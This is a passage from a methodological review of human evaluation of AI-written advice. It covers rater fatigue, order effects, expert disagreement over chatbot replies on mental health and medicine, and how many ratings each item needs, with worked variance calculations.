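In early experiments on contrast effects, students gave a mediocre essay higher scores after poor essays than after good ones. Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, found the opposite among 88 qualified raters marking an English test for university entrance in China. Over five days, the raters gave 146,727 scores to 67,500 essays, which a computer distributed at random.

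Scores ran from 0 to 20, and the researchers counted 16 or more as high. A rater whose previous nine scores were all high gave the next essay about 1.8 points more than a rater with no high scores among the nine, after allowing for the student's other results. Nine high scores in a row were very rare. The more common difference between four high scores and one corresponded to about 0.6 points, or 13% of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in raters with more experience and stronger in those who often disagreed with their colleagues.

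Some of this may be drift in raters' leniency. A rater who is lenient all Tuesday afternoon will give a run of high scores, so the previous nine scores will predict the next even if no essay affects how another is scored. The model allowed for each rater's general leniency but not for changes in it over the five days. The student experiments avoid this problem because the researchers chose which essays came first.

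Zhao and colleagues also found that unexplained variation did not depend on an essay's place in the sequence. If raters had made more random mistakes as they tired, this variation should have grown.

Carry-over affects comparisons between AI and human advice even when the order is random. A rater may score a 22-word Reddit comment lower straight after a polished chatbot reply than after another short comment. Shuffling makes the order fair, but raters still judge human comments against the chatbot replies they remember, so their scores may not reflect how the comments would look to someone reading a forum.

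### Three students and 3,565 tweets

A recent study of text labelling seems to show a steep decline. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students of African languages label tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After practising on 65 tweets, the students worked through seven batches of about 500 between March and May. Randolph's kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five labels, two students agreed on average on about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end.

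Speed did not explain the fall in agreement. The students went from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under nine by the sixth batch, but they sped up most while agreement was still high. They also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on those they disagreed on. Getting faster is a normal part of learning. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, note that labelling time drops quickly and then levels off, and cite studies in which labels became more reliable towards the end of a session.

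The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who worked at the same time had similar energy levels and read borderline tweets in similar ways. They recommend asking annotators to finish each batch within a set period.

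Another possibility is that the labels were not independent. According to the paper, the students worked separately and could not see each other's labels. But three students labelled the same tweet within a minute 901 times, while only 120 tweets had a gap of between a minute and an hour. At 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, students who label the same tweet within a minute can be only a few tweets apart. If they had just worked on the same afternoon, each at their own pace, they would soon have been further apart. They may have sat together and gone through the tweets in step, which would have let them discuss the answers.

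The kappas better fit the explanation that the students conferred. If a shared frame of mind faded with time, labels made half an hour apart should agree more than labels made 12 hours apart, but kappa was 0.80 for both. It rose to 0.98 only when the students labelled at nearly the same time. This does not prove that they conferred, but the researchers could easily find out by asking them.

If the students did confer, their agreement declined less than it appeared to. Leaving out the 901 tweets lowers the overall kappa from 0.76 to 0.68. If the students had done two-thirds of the first batch together, that batch would score 0.92 even if their independent agreement was only 0.80. The drop to 0.60 would then be 0.20 instead of 0.32, which is still large.

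Fatigue could account for some of the remaining drop. Abdulmumin and colleagues use the term "autopilot" for the students' growing tendency to repeat the same label. The average run of identical labels rose from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. But the mix of tweets also affects the length of runs. Three equally common labels in random order produce an average run of 1.5, while a batch that is half negative, 45% neutral and 5% positive produces 1.8 without any loss of attention.

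The later batches also coincided with tests and deadlines, and the seventh took a month to finish. The students may have lost interest in a long project without tiring in any one session. They were also sorting tweets into categories, so the result is weak evidence of how well doctors or therapists would judge advice over a long session.

### Nurses late in a shift

Decision fatigue is the theory that making many decisions tires people and makes their later decisions worse. A well-known study found that judges were more likely to grant parole in the morning or after a food break. Studies of doctors have reported similar patterns, such as more antibiotic prescriptions later in the day.

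*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) examines nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone. The nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls around eight in the morning and 21.1% around midnight. People who ring at midnight may be more ill, so this difference alone doesn't show that the nurses were fatigued.

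The researchers therefore compared nurses who were taking calls at the same time of day. In the afternoon, nurses on the morning shift had been at work for an average of 6.5 hours, and nurses on the afternoon shift for 0.6 hours. Calls went to both groups more or less at random. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings and choose their own most common rating more often. They fixed these predictions and the analysis before getting access to the data.

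Neither prediction held. The two groups' urgency ratings differed by only 0.05 standard deviations across 9,648 calls. The researchers also compared calls before and after breaks, and each of their four main tests favoured no effect over the predicted one by more than 22 to 1.

This is strong evidence against a large general effect, but the study did not measure accuracy. Nobody knows how urgent each call really was, so tired nurses could have overestimated the urgency of some calls and underestimated others more often without changing the average much. The nurses also had software to guide them through the symptoms, which might protect against fatigue as a detailed rubric could.

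Other studies have found declines in accuracy. AuntMinnie's *long shifts may reduce radiologists ability to focus* describes an experiment in which radiologists examined images of wrists, ankles, ribs and other bones. The area under the curve, which is roughly the chance that a reader finds a random abnormal image more suspicious than a random normal one, was 0.885 in early sessions and 0.852 in late ones. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which financial analysts were less accurate when they issued many in a day. However, analysts probably issue more forecasts on days with a lot of news, when earnings may be harder to forecast.

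Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue that experiments are a poor guide to real work because the participants know that no patient will suffer if they miss something. This is a good reason to trust field data about nurses and mammogram readers, but those data may not apply to expert panels, because rating AI advice for a study is more like the experiments, in that no one is harmed if a therapist skims a reply late in a session. In the closest case to such a panel, Bentley and colleagues found broadly stable agreement among the VERA-MH clinicians, who received feedback between batches.

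### How much work panels do

The workload of people who rate AI-written text varies widely between studies. For *F-Actor* (2026), which tested models that generate spoken conversation, 12 computer science researchers each rated 60 dialogues. Seven people each compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories for *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three undergraduates produced 10,800 labels of models' answers.

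| Study | Raters | Items per rater | Time per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When AI Gives Advice*, main study | 161 people in advice-giving jobs | 8 replies | 21 minutes (median) |
| Bentley and colleagues | 6 clinicians | 45 conversations on average | Spread over three batches |
| *F-Actor* | 12 computer science researchers | 60 dialogues | 56 minutes on average |
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | 7 annotators | 60 pairs of stories | About 5 hours at the median pace |
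| Badawi and colleagues | 6 graduate trainees | About 820 replies | About 27 hours |
| *Flaw or Artifact?* | 3 undergraduates | 3,600 labels | About 6 hours |

None of these studies randomly assigned raters to different workloads, so none can show how a heavier load affects judgement. The number of items is also a poor measure of effort. The undergraduates spent about six seconds on each label because they only had to judge whether an answer was correct, while the story readers took a median of 5.2 minutes per pair.

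The researchers who collected the story ratings looked for fatigue by plotting each reader's time per pair in sequence. Such plots are useful for spotting a reader who suddenly starts to rush, but a gradual increase in speed is weak evidence of fatigue, as the mammogram readers show.

Some teams schedule breaks as a precaution. In *BanglaMemeX*, Sakib, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) scheduled them for three students who each spent about 500 hours labelling and explaining memes in Bangla, some of them hateful. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the breaks improved the labels.

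### A test that would settle the matter

A team could test the effect of long sessions on experts for a few thousand dollars. If 60 therapists each rated 60 replies at two minutes per reply, about the pace of Badawi and colleagues' trainees, each would work for two hours. At the same $40 an hour, the ratings would cost $4,800 in total.

The team divides the replies into three blocks, A, B and C, and randomly assigns a third of the therapists to each of the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, so each block comes first, second and third equally often. Within each block, every therapist sees the replies in a different random order, with human and AI replies mixed together. Differences between early and late scores then cannot come from the replies themselves.

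Each block also contains anchor items, which are replies already known to be safe or seriously flawed. Other experts plant a serious error in five of the 20 replies and confirm that the other 15 are safe. Together, the therapists make 300 judgements of flawed replies in their first blocks and 300 in their last. If the judgements are independent, this gives about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of errors caught.

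The safe replies are just as important. If therapists flag fewer flawed replies as the session goes on, they have become more lenient if they also flag fewer safe ones, but worse at telling the two apart if they flag more safe ones.

Practice might improve the therapists' ratings as fast as fatigue worsens them, which would hide the effect of fatigue in this design. To separate the two, the team randomly gives half of the therapists a 15-minute break between blocks. A break should relieve tiredness without erasing what they have learned, so if fatigue matters, the group with breaks should do better late in the session.

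A few replies should also appear twice for the same therapist, once in the first block and once in the last, to measure drift and occasion noise. Some therapists will remember their earlier answers, so occasion noise will probably look smaller than it is.

The analysis then adds position to the usual model of a score:

score = item + rater + b × position + s_r × position + c × quality of previous reply + error

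The coefficient b is the drift that all raters share, and s_r is rater r's departure from it. A positive c means assimilation and a negative c means contrast. The team should measure the previous reply's quality by the average score that other therapists gave it, because the rater's own last score would mix carry-over with drift, as it may have done in the Chinese essay study. The model should also allow error size to vary with position. Errors that grow during the session suggest fatigue, and errors that shrink suggest learning.

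Very small panels can use a simpler method from breast screening. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol for the trial behind the English mammogram data, explains that two readers normally go through a batch of 30 to 50 women in the same order, so lapses late in the batch affect the same women in both readings. The trial gave the second reader a different order. Two surgeons rating 110 chatbot answers each could do the same at no extra cost by starting from opposite ends of the list.

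## Whether disagreement between experts is error or a difference of standards

Experts disagree even when they are attentive and well rested. Most teams average the scores or take a majority vote, which works well if the differences are mistakes that cancel out. But if the experts want different things from a reply, averaging can hide a real dispute over standards.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

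Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) make the best case that experts disagree because they hold different standards, in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and collected 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales and discussing their differences. Each then rated every reply on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it. The factors included severity of potential harm, empathy, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply explains the limits of AI and when to seek professional help.

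The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on every factor. ICC(2,1) ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and even the mean of their three scores had a reliability of only 0.22 to 0.56. Their scores differed most for replies about hallucinations, suicidal thoughts, self-harm and delusions, where a bad reply could do a lot of damage, and least for replies about ADHD.

In the paper, Rater C, a psychiatrist, gave 92% of the replies a 2 for boundaries. C said in a later interview that a reply earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. C thought this mattered because a chatbot cannot detect how isolated its users are or who they could turn to. Rater A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and was not presented as therapy.

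The interviews also suggested broader differences. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and thought that a safe but cold reply could put people off. Expert C looked for awareness of the user's culture. Jafari and colleagues consider all three positions legitimate in psychiatry. They doubt that more discussion would reveal which is correct, and warn that it might only produce conformity.

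They conclude that averaging creates a standard no expert holds. Suppose A gives a reply a 4 for boundaries and C gives it a 2. The average is 3, which on their scale describes a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive. Neither psychiatrist thinks that describes the reply. A developer would learn much more from the separate scores and the reasons for them. Adding a sentence saying the user is talking to an AI would probably satisfy C without bothering A, though B might find it off-putting.

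### One strict rater or three philosophies?

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, but differences in leniency alone can push alpha below zero. If two raters give every reply a 4 and a third gives every reply a 2, two of the three pairs of raters disagree about each reply, so the observed disagreement is 2/3. Two scores drawn at random from the whole set differ 4/9 of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − (2/3) / (4/9), or −0.5, even though each rater gave every reply the same score.

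The restricted-range problem can also make alpha negative, as it did in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) for the four models on which the raters agreed most.

The ICC for boundaries suggests that the psychiatrists did not react in opposite ways. It was low (0.087, confidence interval 0.051 to 0.123) but positive, which is possible only if raters' scores tend on average to rise and fall together. It was low mainly because the three psychiatrists' averages were far apart, at 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13. Those averages have a variance of 0.82, while the variance around each psychiatrist's own average was roughly 0.4, judging by the score distributions in the paper. About two thirds of the variation was therefore level noise, meaning differences between the psychiatrists' averages. Excluding it would raise the ICC to about 0.27.

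The paper also reports that when A gave a reply a 4 for boundaries, C gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, so a 4 from A made a 2 from C only slightly more likely.

The dispute over boundaries looks like one rater, C, applying a stricter rule, which is a simpler explanation than three raters holding different philosophies. This doesn't mean C's strictness is an error.

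The rating scale may have caused the dispute. Level 2 for boundaries reads "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while level 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation to seek professional care. A reply that sends the user to a doctor without mentioning AI fits half of each description. C seems to have based their rating on the missing disclaimer, and A on the referral. If they had instead answered a yes-or-no question about each, they would probably have agreed on what the reply contained and could have disagreed only about how much it mattered.

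The paper also gets C's outlook partly wrong. Jafari and colleagues say C found the replies more harmful and less helpful than the other psychiatrists did, and they take this as a sign of a coherent framework. But a 5 on their harm scales means no harm, and C's average harm scores were the highest of the three, at 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, which means C rated the replies the least harmful.

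The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on dangerous subjects, but the difference was small. On a five-point scale, scores for replies about suicidal thoughts lay on average 0.137 points further from their mean than scores for replies about ADHD. The p-value of 0.022 is weaker evidence than it looks because the comparison takes categories from near the top and the bottom of a list of ten. If nearly all the ADHD replies were good, the psychiatrists also had less room to disagree about them.

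The study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it cannot show whether other culturally minded psychiatrists would score as C did. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their result an existence proof and asking for replication with other panels.

### Can experts explain their own scores?

The interviews took place after the rating, and people can give sincere reasons for choices they never made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people on Prolific choose the better of two AI responses and then justify the choice. On a fifth of the trials, they were secretly shown the response they had rejected when asked to justify their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. These were lay people making quick choices about unfamiliar text, so experts who have applied the same rule hundreds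 of times may well know their own reasons better.

Experts' accounts of how they scored can be unreliable too. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked nine language-technology and IT specialists to describe how they had scored business proposals, then had a language model predict each person's scores. Adding the specialists' stated criteria made the predictions worse for seven of the nine and better for only one. Lin and colleagues suggest that some criteria were rationalisations made after scoring, but they still see the disagreement between experts as real diversity. The evidence is weak either way, because the model was small, matched fewer than 40% of any specialist's scores in this test, and may have used the criteria poorly.

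C's explanation is more convincing than most because other people can check it against the data Jafari and colleagues have released. If it is right, most of the 28 replies that did not get a 2 should be ones that reminded the user they were talking to an AI.

Fatigue is harder to rule out, because each psychiatrist gave 2,880 scores and the paper does not report how long the sessions lasted, whether there were breaks or whether fatigue affected the scores. C's averages for the eight factors ranged from 2.13 to 4.78, so C was not giving everything a habitual 2, as a tired rater might. Fatigue could explain some of the disagreement on factors such as relevance and correctness, for which the psychiatrists offered no such specific rule.

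### 60,896 yes-or-no judgements

Borgohain and Mariathas studied disagreement among many more experts. In the HealthBench data they used, 186 physicians judged whether responses met specific criteria on matters such as emergency referrals or asking for missing information. Each of the 29,511 cases paired one response with one criterion, and exactly two physicians judged 94% of the cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

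The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variance in the "met" and "not met" labels. The criterion explained 15.8%, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%.

That remainder includes real differences between cases as well as disagreement, and we can roughly separate the two using the disagreement rate. With yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two physicians disagree, or about 0.11 of the total variance of 0.18. So roughly 60% of the variation comes from physicians disagreeing about the same case, and 40% from differences between cases.

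A standard like C's would make a physician strict on one criterion and ordinary on the rest. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for this pattern in the model, it seems to have accounted for about 8% of the total, which was more than half of what had been attributed to the criteria.

| Source of variation in the labels | Rough share |
|---|---|
| Differences between cases on which physicians agree | 39% |
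| A physician's general leniency | 2% |
| A physician's strictness on a particular criterion | 8% |
| Pattern noise on single cases, mixed with occasion noise | 51% |

Stable personal standards account for only about a sixth of the disagreement in these data. Most of the rest is specific to individual cases, and because no physician judged the same case twice, the data cannot separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of the 81.8%, but this is a guess based on a study of pathologists, and only repeat ratings could confirm it.

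### Missing context and real uncertainty

Borgohain and Mariathas also compared types of prompt. A separate group of physicians had already marked whether each prompt involved uncertainty that more information could resolve, uncertainty in medicine itself, or neither.

| Type of prompt | Cases with disagreement | Odds of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | Baseline |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 times |
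| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 times |

If a user asks about a dose without giving their age, one physician may imagine a healthy adult and another a frail one. B made the same point about the psychiatric replies, where each rater had to imagine the person asking. Some apparent differences in standards may be differences in the imagined patient, which a fuller prompt could remove.

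The comparison may exaggerate the effect of missing context. Physicians disagreed most (30%) on criteria about seeking context, which probably come up more often when context is missing, and the analysis does not appear to adjust for this. The type of prompt also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain even if every prompt included the missing context.

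Two physicians can agree that the research is unsettled, agree that a response should admit it, and both mark the criterion as met, so the result for real medical uncertainty is not evidence against different standards. Disagreement over values is a separate matter, and it may play a part. Criteria that required a value judgement produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones, though the wording and length of the text together explained only 1.2% of the variation.

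### Broad scores and specific questions

The psychiatrists differed greatly in leniency, while the HealthBench physicians hardly differed at all. Much of this contrast is probably due to the format of the questions. A rater asked "How good are the boundaries, from 1 to 5?" has to decide what counts, how much it counts and what a 3 means. "Did the response recommend emergency care?" leaves much less room for a personal standard. The panels also differed in size and subject, so the comparison cannot prove that format was the cause.

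Specific questions can produce agreement between clinicians even on suicide. The VERA-MH clinicians reached an alpha of 0.77 with their 30-item form, which counts failing to disclose AI status as a fault with low potential for harm. That rule resolves the disagreement between A and C before rating begins. Bentley and colleagues had one psychologist and two counsellors or family therapists rate each conversation, and the psychologist was in the minority in only 7 of 113 two-to-one splits. If psychologists had held a different standard from the other clinicians, they should have been in the minority far more often.

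Experts can disagree even when the question is specific. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians independently applied the same written criterion to 50 items, and their kappa was 0.47. For HealthBench, the disagreement rate and the proportion of "met" labels imply a kappa of about 0.38. Physicians agreed more in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), where they judged whether answers to clinical questions were correct and had a mean kappa of 0.61.

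In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of format by having six physicians rate answers to 100 patients' questions, sometimes as a whole and sometimes one sentence at a time.

| Quality | Randolph's kappa, whole answers | Randolph's kappa, single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

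The two figures for single sentences come from different ways of combining the ratings. Narrower questions improved agreement on correctness but made agreement on relevance much worse, presumably because a sentence can look irrelevant until someone reads the rest. The gain for correctness may be partly an artefact, because the physicians judged nearly all the sentences correct and Randolph's kappa doesn't adjust for how often raters use each label.

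Agreement about risks stayed low in both formats. Bologna and colleagues suggest this is because raters have to notice what an answer leaves out. Boundaries pose a similar problem, since a missing disclaimer matters only to a rater who expects one. A checklist of the warnings each answer needs might help, but experts would first have to agree on the list.

### Ten geriatricians who mostly approved

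*Expert Evaluation of the Perceived Accuracy, Relevance, and Safety* (Martini, 2026) reports less troubling results from another panel, which used broad five-point scales. Ten German geriatricians rated 50 ChatGPT answers to common questions about conditions such as osteoporosis and dementia. The median was 4.32 for accuracy, 4.51 for relevance and 1.59 for potential harm, where lower is better.

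Martini measured agreement on how to rank the answers with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). W ranged from 0.27 to 0.62, with a median of 0.53. For ten raters, that median corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.48 between pairs of raters. Martini attributes the variation to differences in emphasis and sees little real disagreement about quality.

There are too few data to support this reading. Martini calculated W only within groups of answers on the same condition and type of question, and just 12 of the 75 groups had enough answers, with three or four each. With three answers and ten raters, random ordering would produce a W of 0.27 or more about one time in 15.

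Martini also reports that the scores had a narrow spread, but according to the methods section, the study averaged the ten scores for each answer before calculating the spread. The narrow spread may therefore show only that the answers were about equally good, not that the geriatricians gave similar marks. If five geriatricians gave every answer a 5 and the other five gave every answer a 3, each answer would average 4 and the spread would be zero.

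The geriatricians may well have agreed more than the psychiatrists. Their questions were common, often had established answers, and didn't require them to judge how a chatbot should talk to someone who is suicidal. But Martini did not interview them about their scores, so attributing their disagreement to "emphasis" is as much an interpretation as attributing the psychiatrists' disagreement to "framework".

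### Better questions or separate verdicts?

Borgohain and Mariathas recommend closing the gaps in prompts and having physicians mark which cases lack the information they need. They do not expect better rubrics alone to raise agreement much. They also see value in publishing every physician's label, so that readers can tell a model that was wrong from one that agreed with a minority of the physicians.

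Researchers who want to preserve disagreement call their approach perspectivism. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, which keeps each rater's labels, from a strong form, which also uses the disagreement to train and evaluate models. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording who disagrees with whom, on which items and how confidently, before deciding what a system should do about it.

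Jafari and colleagues want studies to report reliability for each factor and to average scores only for factors with adequate reliability. For the other factors, experts would state their clinical outlook before they start rating, and the study would report scores separately for each outlook. A crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits its callers. When experts disagree about a case, a person would review it or the chatbot would respond more cautiously.

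Keeping every expert's score takes almost no work and prevents a serious warning from being lost when scores are combined. If two clinicians call a reply "best practice" and a third sees a high potential for harm, the majority vote is "best practice", but someone should at least read the reply again. Disagreement is a poor way to choose replies for review, though, when one expert is strict about everything. Expert A's scores for boundaries were 3, 4 or 5, so A and expert C disagreed about at least nine replies in ten, and a person would have to review nearly every reply.

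Separate scores also leave the developer to choose between A's view and C's, because a chatbot either reminds its users that it is an AI or does not. Not every lone dissent should be kept as a perspective, since some dissenters have misread the text. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of ways to model disagreement, treats separating real differences of perspective from noise as a problem for future work.

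A team can sensibly start by fixing the questions: filling in missing context, splitting any factor that combines two qualities, and running a small pilot. If experts still disagree, the team can ask them to write down their standards before they rate a new set of replies, then have other experts use those written standards to predict the scores. Accurate predictions would be good evidence of a real difference in standards, and the team should then report the differing verdicts separately. If the predictions fail, the written standards do not explain the scores, and the team has no good reason yet to attribute the disagreement to different standards.

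## How many ratings an item needs

Expert time is expensive, so a team has to decide how to spread its ratings. 1,000 ratings cost about $1,330 at the pay and pace of Badawi and colleagues' trainees. For that amount, a team could buy one rating for each of 1,000 replies, or ten for each of 100. Researchers disagree about which is better, mostly because they want to learn different things from the ratings.

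### From one expert to more than ten

hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), part of a guide for teams that build AI products, recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint a single expert as a "benevolent dictator". For a mental health chatbot, this might be a psychologist. A single expert prevents conflicts between raters, and a team that wants five experts to judge one conversation may be trying to make its product do too much. Companies that work in several fields or cultures may need more raters, and should then measure their agreement.

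The guide offers no data, but its advice makes sense when the expert's job is to set a standard. For example, one psychologist can decide whether a company's chatbot will remind users that it is an AI. The decision will depend heavily on whom the company appoints, because experts can disagree, as Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists did over boundaries. But a published claim about what psychiatrists think needs ratings from more than one psychiatrist.

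A study can also collect one rating for most items and check a sample with a second rating. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied a GPT-4o tool that advised clinicians during consultations at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The clinic network chose 30 Kenyan doctors from 162 applicants as raters. They attended a half-day workshop and passed a calibration test on 30 records. The doctors then reviewed 1,469 consultations in batches of 30, and each doctor took two to four batches. A second doctor scored a random 10% of the consultations without seeing the first doctor's scores.

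The doctors found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8%), and 37 of these (2.5% of all consultations) raised major safety concerns. To estimate a rate like this, rating many consultations matters more than getting many opinions on each one. Agweyu and colleagues planned for 1,500 records because that would be enough to estimate a rate of 2% to within one percentage point, even if similarities between records doubled the variance.

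The 10% sample can show whether the doctors agreed in general, but it is too small to show whether they agreed about the rare cases that matter most. Only about 147 consultations had a second review, and at a rate of 2.5%, about four of those would have raised a major safety concern. The article gives its agreement figures only in a supplementary table.

One doctor reported ten of the 37 major concerns. Nobody reviewed more than 120 consultations, so at the average rate this doctor would have found at most about three. The doctor may have been unusually strict, unusually careful, or happened to get batches with more problems. Leaving out this doctor's reviews would lower the rate of major concerns from 2.5% to about 2%. The team later audited the major concerns and found that many were judgement calls.

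Second reviews would have been more useful if the team had assigned some of them to flagged cases. Reviewing all 115 flagged consultations again, plus a random 10% of the rest, would have taken about 250 second reviews instead of 147. The random sample is essential because rechecking only the flagged cases can remove false alarms but not find harm that the first doctor missed.

Korn and Welty (2026) of Google report in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five ratings per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. They simulated thousands of ways to divide a budget between items and raters, with 100 to 50,000 items and 1 to 500 raters per item. The simulations drew on real datasets, such as social media comments rated for toxicity. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if a team divided them well.

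*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, one measure needed at least 25 ratings per item to show a significant difference between two simulated models. Collecting 25 ratings per item from an expert panel at $1.33 a rating would cost about $33,000.

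In these simulations, the human ratings are the answer key, and models are scored on how closely they match it, for instance when predicting how toxic people will find a comment. The measure that needed 25 ratings was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's answers and the human average for each item. An advice study has a different purpose, so the simulations do not show that it needs 25 experts per reply.

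Random errors do not cancel out when distances are averaged, because a distance is never negative. Suppose one model always matches the true average opinion and another is always 0.2 points off. If the measured gap between model and human answers has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the two models' average distances will be about 0.80 and 0.81. Adding items makes these averages more precise, but the difference between them stays tiny. Reducing the random error to 0.2 points, which takes 25 times as many responses per item, changes the distances to about 0.16 and 0.23.

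When experts score the quality of advice directly, a chance error is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so errors largely cancel out over many items. Even in the simulations, the best way to split the budget between items and ratings per item depended on the measure. When Homan and colleagues counted only which model came closer on each item, extra items helped more than extra ratings. Korn and Welty likewise recommend more items for checking a model against the majority vote, and more raters for capturing the range of opinion.

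### Comparing two averages

Suppose a team wants to know how much better one chatbot's advice is than another's on average. Both chatbots reply to the same N requests. R raters share the work equally, and K of them judge each request, scoring both replies. Each score is a sum:

score = overall mean + system + request + rater + (request × system) + (rater × system) + residual

The request and rater effects cancel out when the team subtracts one average from the other. The errors that remain have three variances:

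- a, the request-by-system variance: a chatbot may do unusually well on some requests and badly on others.
- b, the rater-by-system variance: some raters like a particular chatbot's style more than others do.
- e, the residual variance: everything else that affects a single score.

The variance of the difference between the two averages is

variance = 2(a/N + b/R + e/(NK))

The 2 is there because each chatbot's average has its own errors. The standard error is the square root of the variance. The table uses invented values: a = 0.3, b = 0.06 and e = 1.2.

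| Requests (N) | Raters (R) | Ratings per reply (K) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 300 | 3 | 3 | 0.21 |
| Unlimited | 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 300 | 150 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 150 | 3 | 0.07 |
| 900 | 150 | 1 | 0.06 |

With three raters, tripling the number of ratings barely reduces the standard error, because 80% of the variance comes from the three people's tastes. Spreading the same number of ratings across 150 raters cuts the standard error by more than half. A study usually has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which is roughly 0.6 points with three raters and 0.3 points with 150.

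A small trained panel does best when a detailed rubric makes everyone judge the chatbots by the same standard. In the formula, b would then be close to zero, and three raters would also reach a standard error of 0.10. The result would describe how the chatbots perform by that rubric, not what experts in general prefer. Similarly, if a company takes one expert's judgement as the standard, that expert's differences from other experts are not errors.

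For a fixed number of raters and ratings, the standard error is lowest with one rating per reply, because spreading the ratings over more requests reduces a/N and leaves the other two terms unchanged. If the invented variances applied to *When AI Gives Advice*, with its 161 raters and 50 posts, the standard error would be 0.14. Giving every rater two posts that nobody else saw would have spread the same work over 322 posts and lowered the standard error to 0.10. However, the team would still have needed to give some posts to several people to measure agreement.

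New requests are sometimes expensive. GDPval's tasks came from experienced professionals, and writing one takes far longer than copying a post from Reddit. If a new request costs c and having one rater judge both replies costs d, the most efficient number of ratings per reply is

K = √((c/d) × (e/a))

With the same variances, it is worth collecting six ratings per reply if a request costs nine times as much as a judgement, but one rating is enough if requests are almost free.

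A study of real translation ratings supports collecting one rating per item. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in machine translations of 181 documents into German and Chinese. Three translators judged every version of each document, with 15 versions in German and 13 in Chinese. The researchers then drew many smaller studies from these ratings and counted how often a repeat study ranked the systems in the same order wherever the original had found a significant difference. One rating for each document gave more repeatable rankings than two ratings for half as many documents.

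The translators' disagreements partly averaged out across documents. Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. When two translators ranked the systems on a single document, tau was 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. When the researchers ranked the systems on all the documents that both translators had judged, tau rose to 0.69 for German and 0.85 for Chinese.

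Riley and colleagues caution that their raters were experts who knew the task well and other tasks may have different patterns of error. Their pools of seven and six translators were also too small to show how much a panel of 150 would help. But the experiment shows that, at least for ranking systems, low agreement about single documents does not necessarily justify buying second ratings.

### Scoring one reply or finding a minority view

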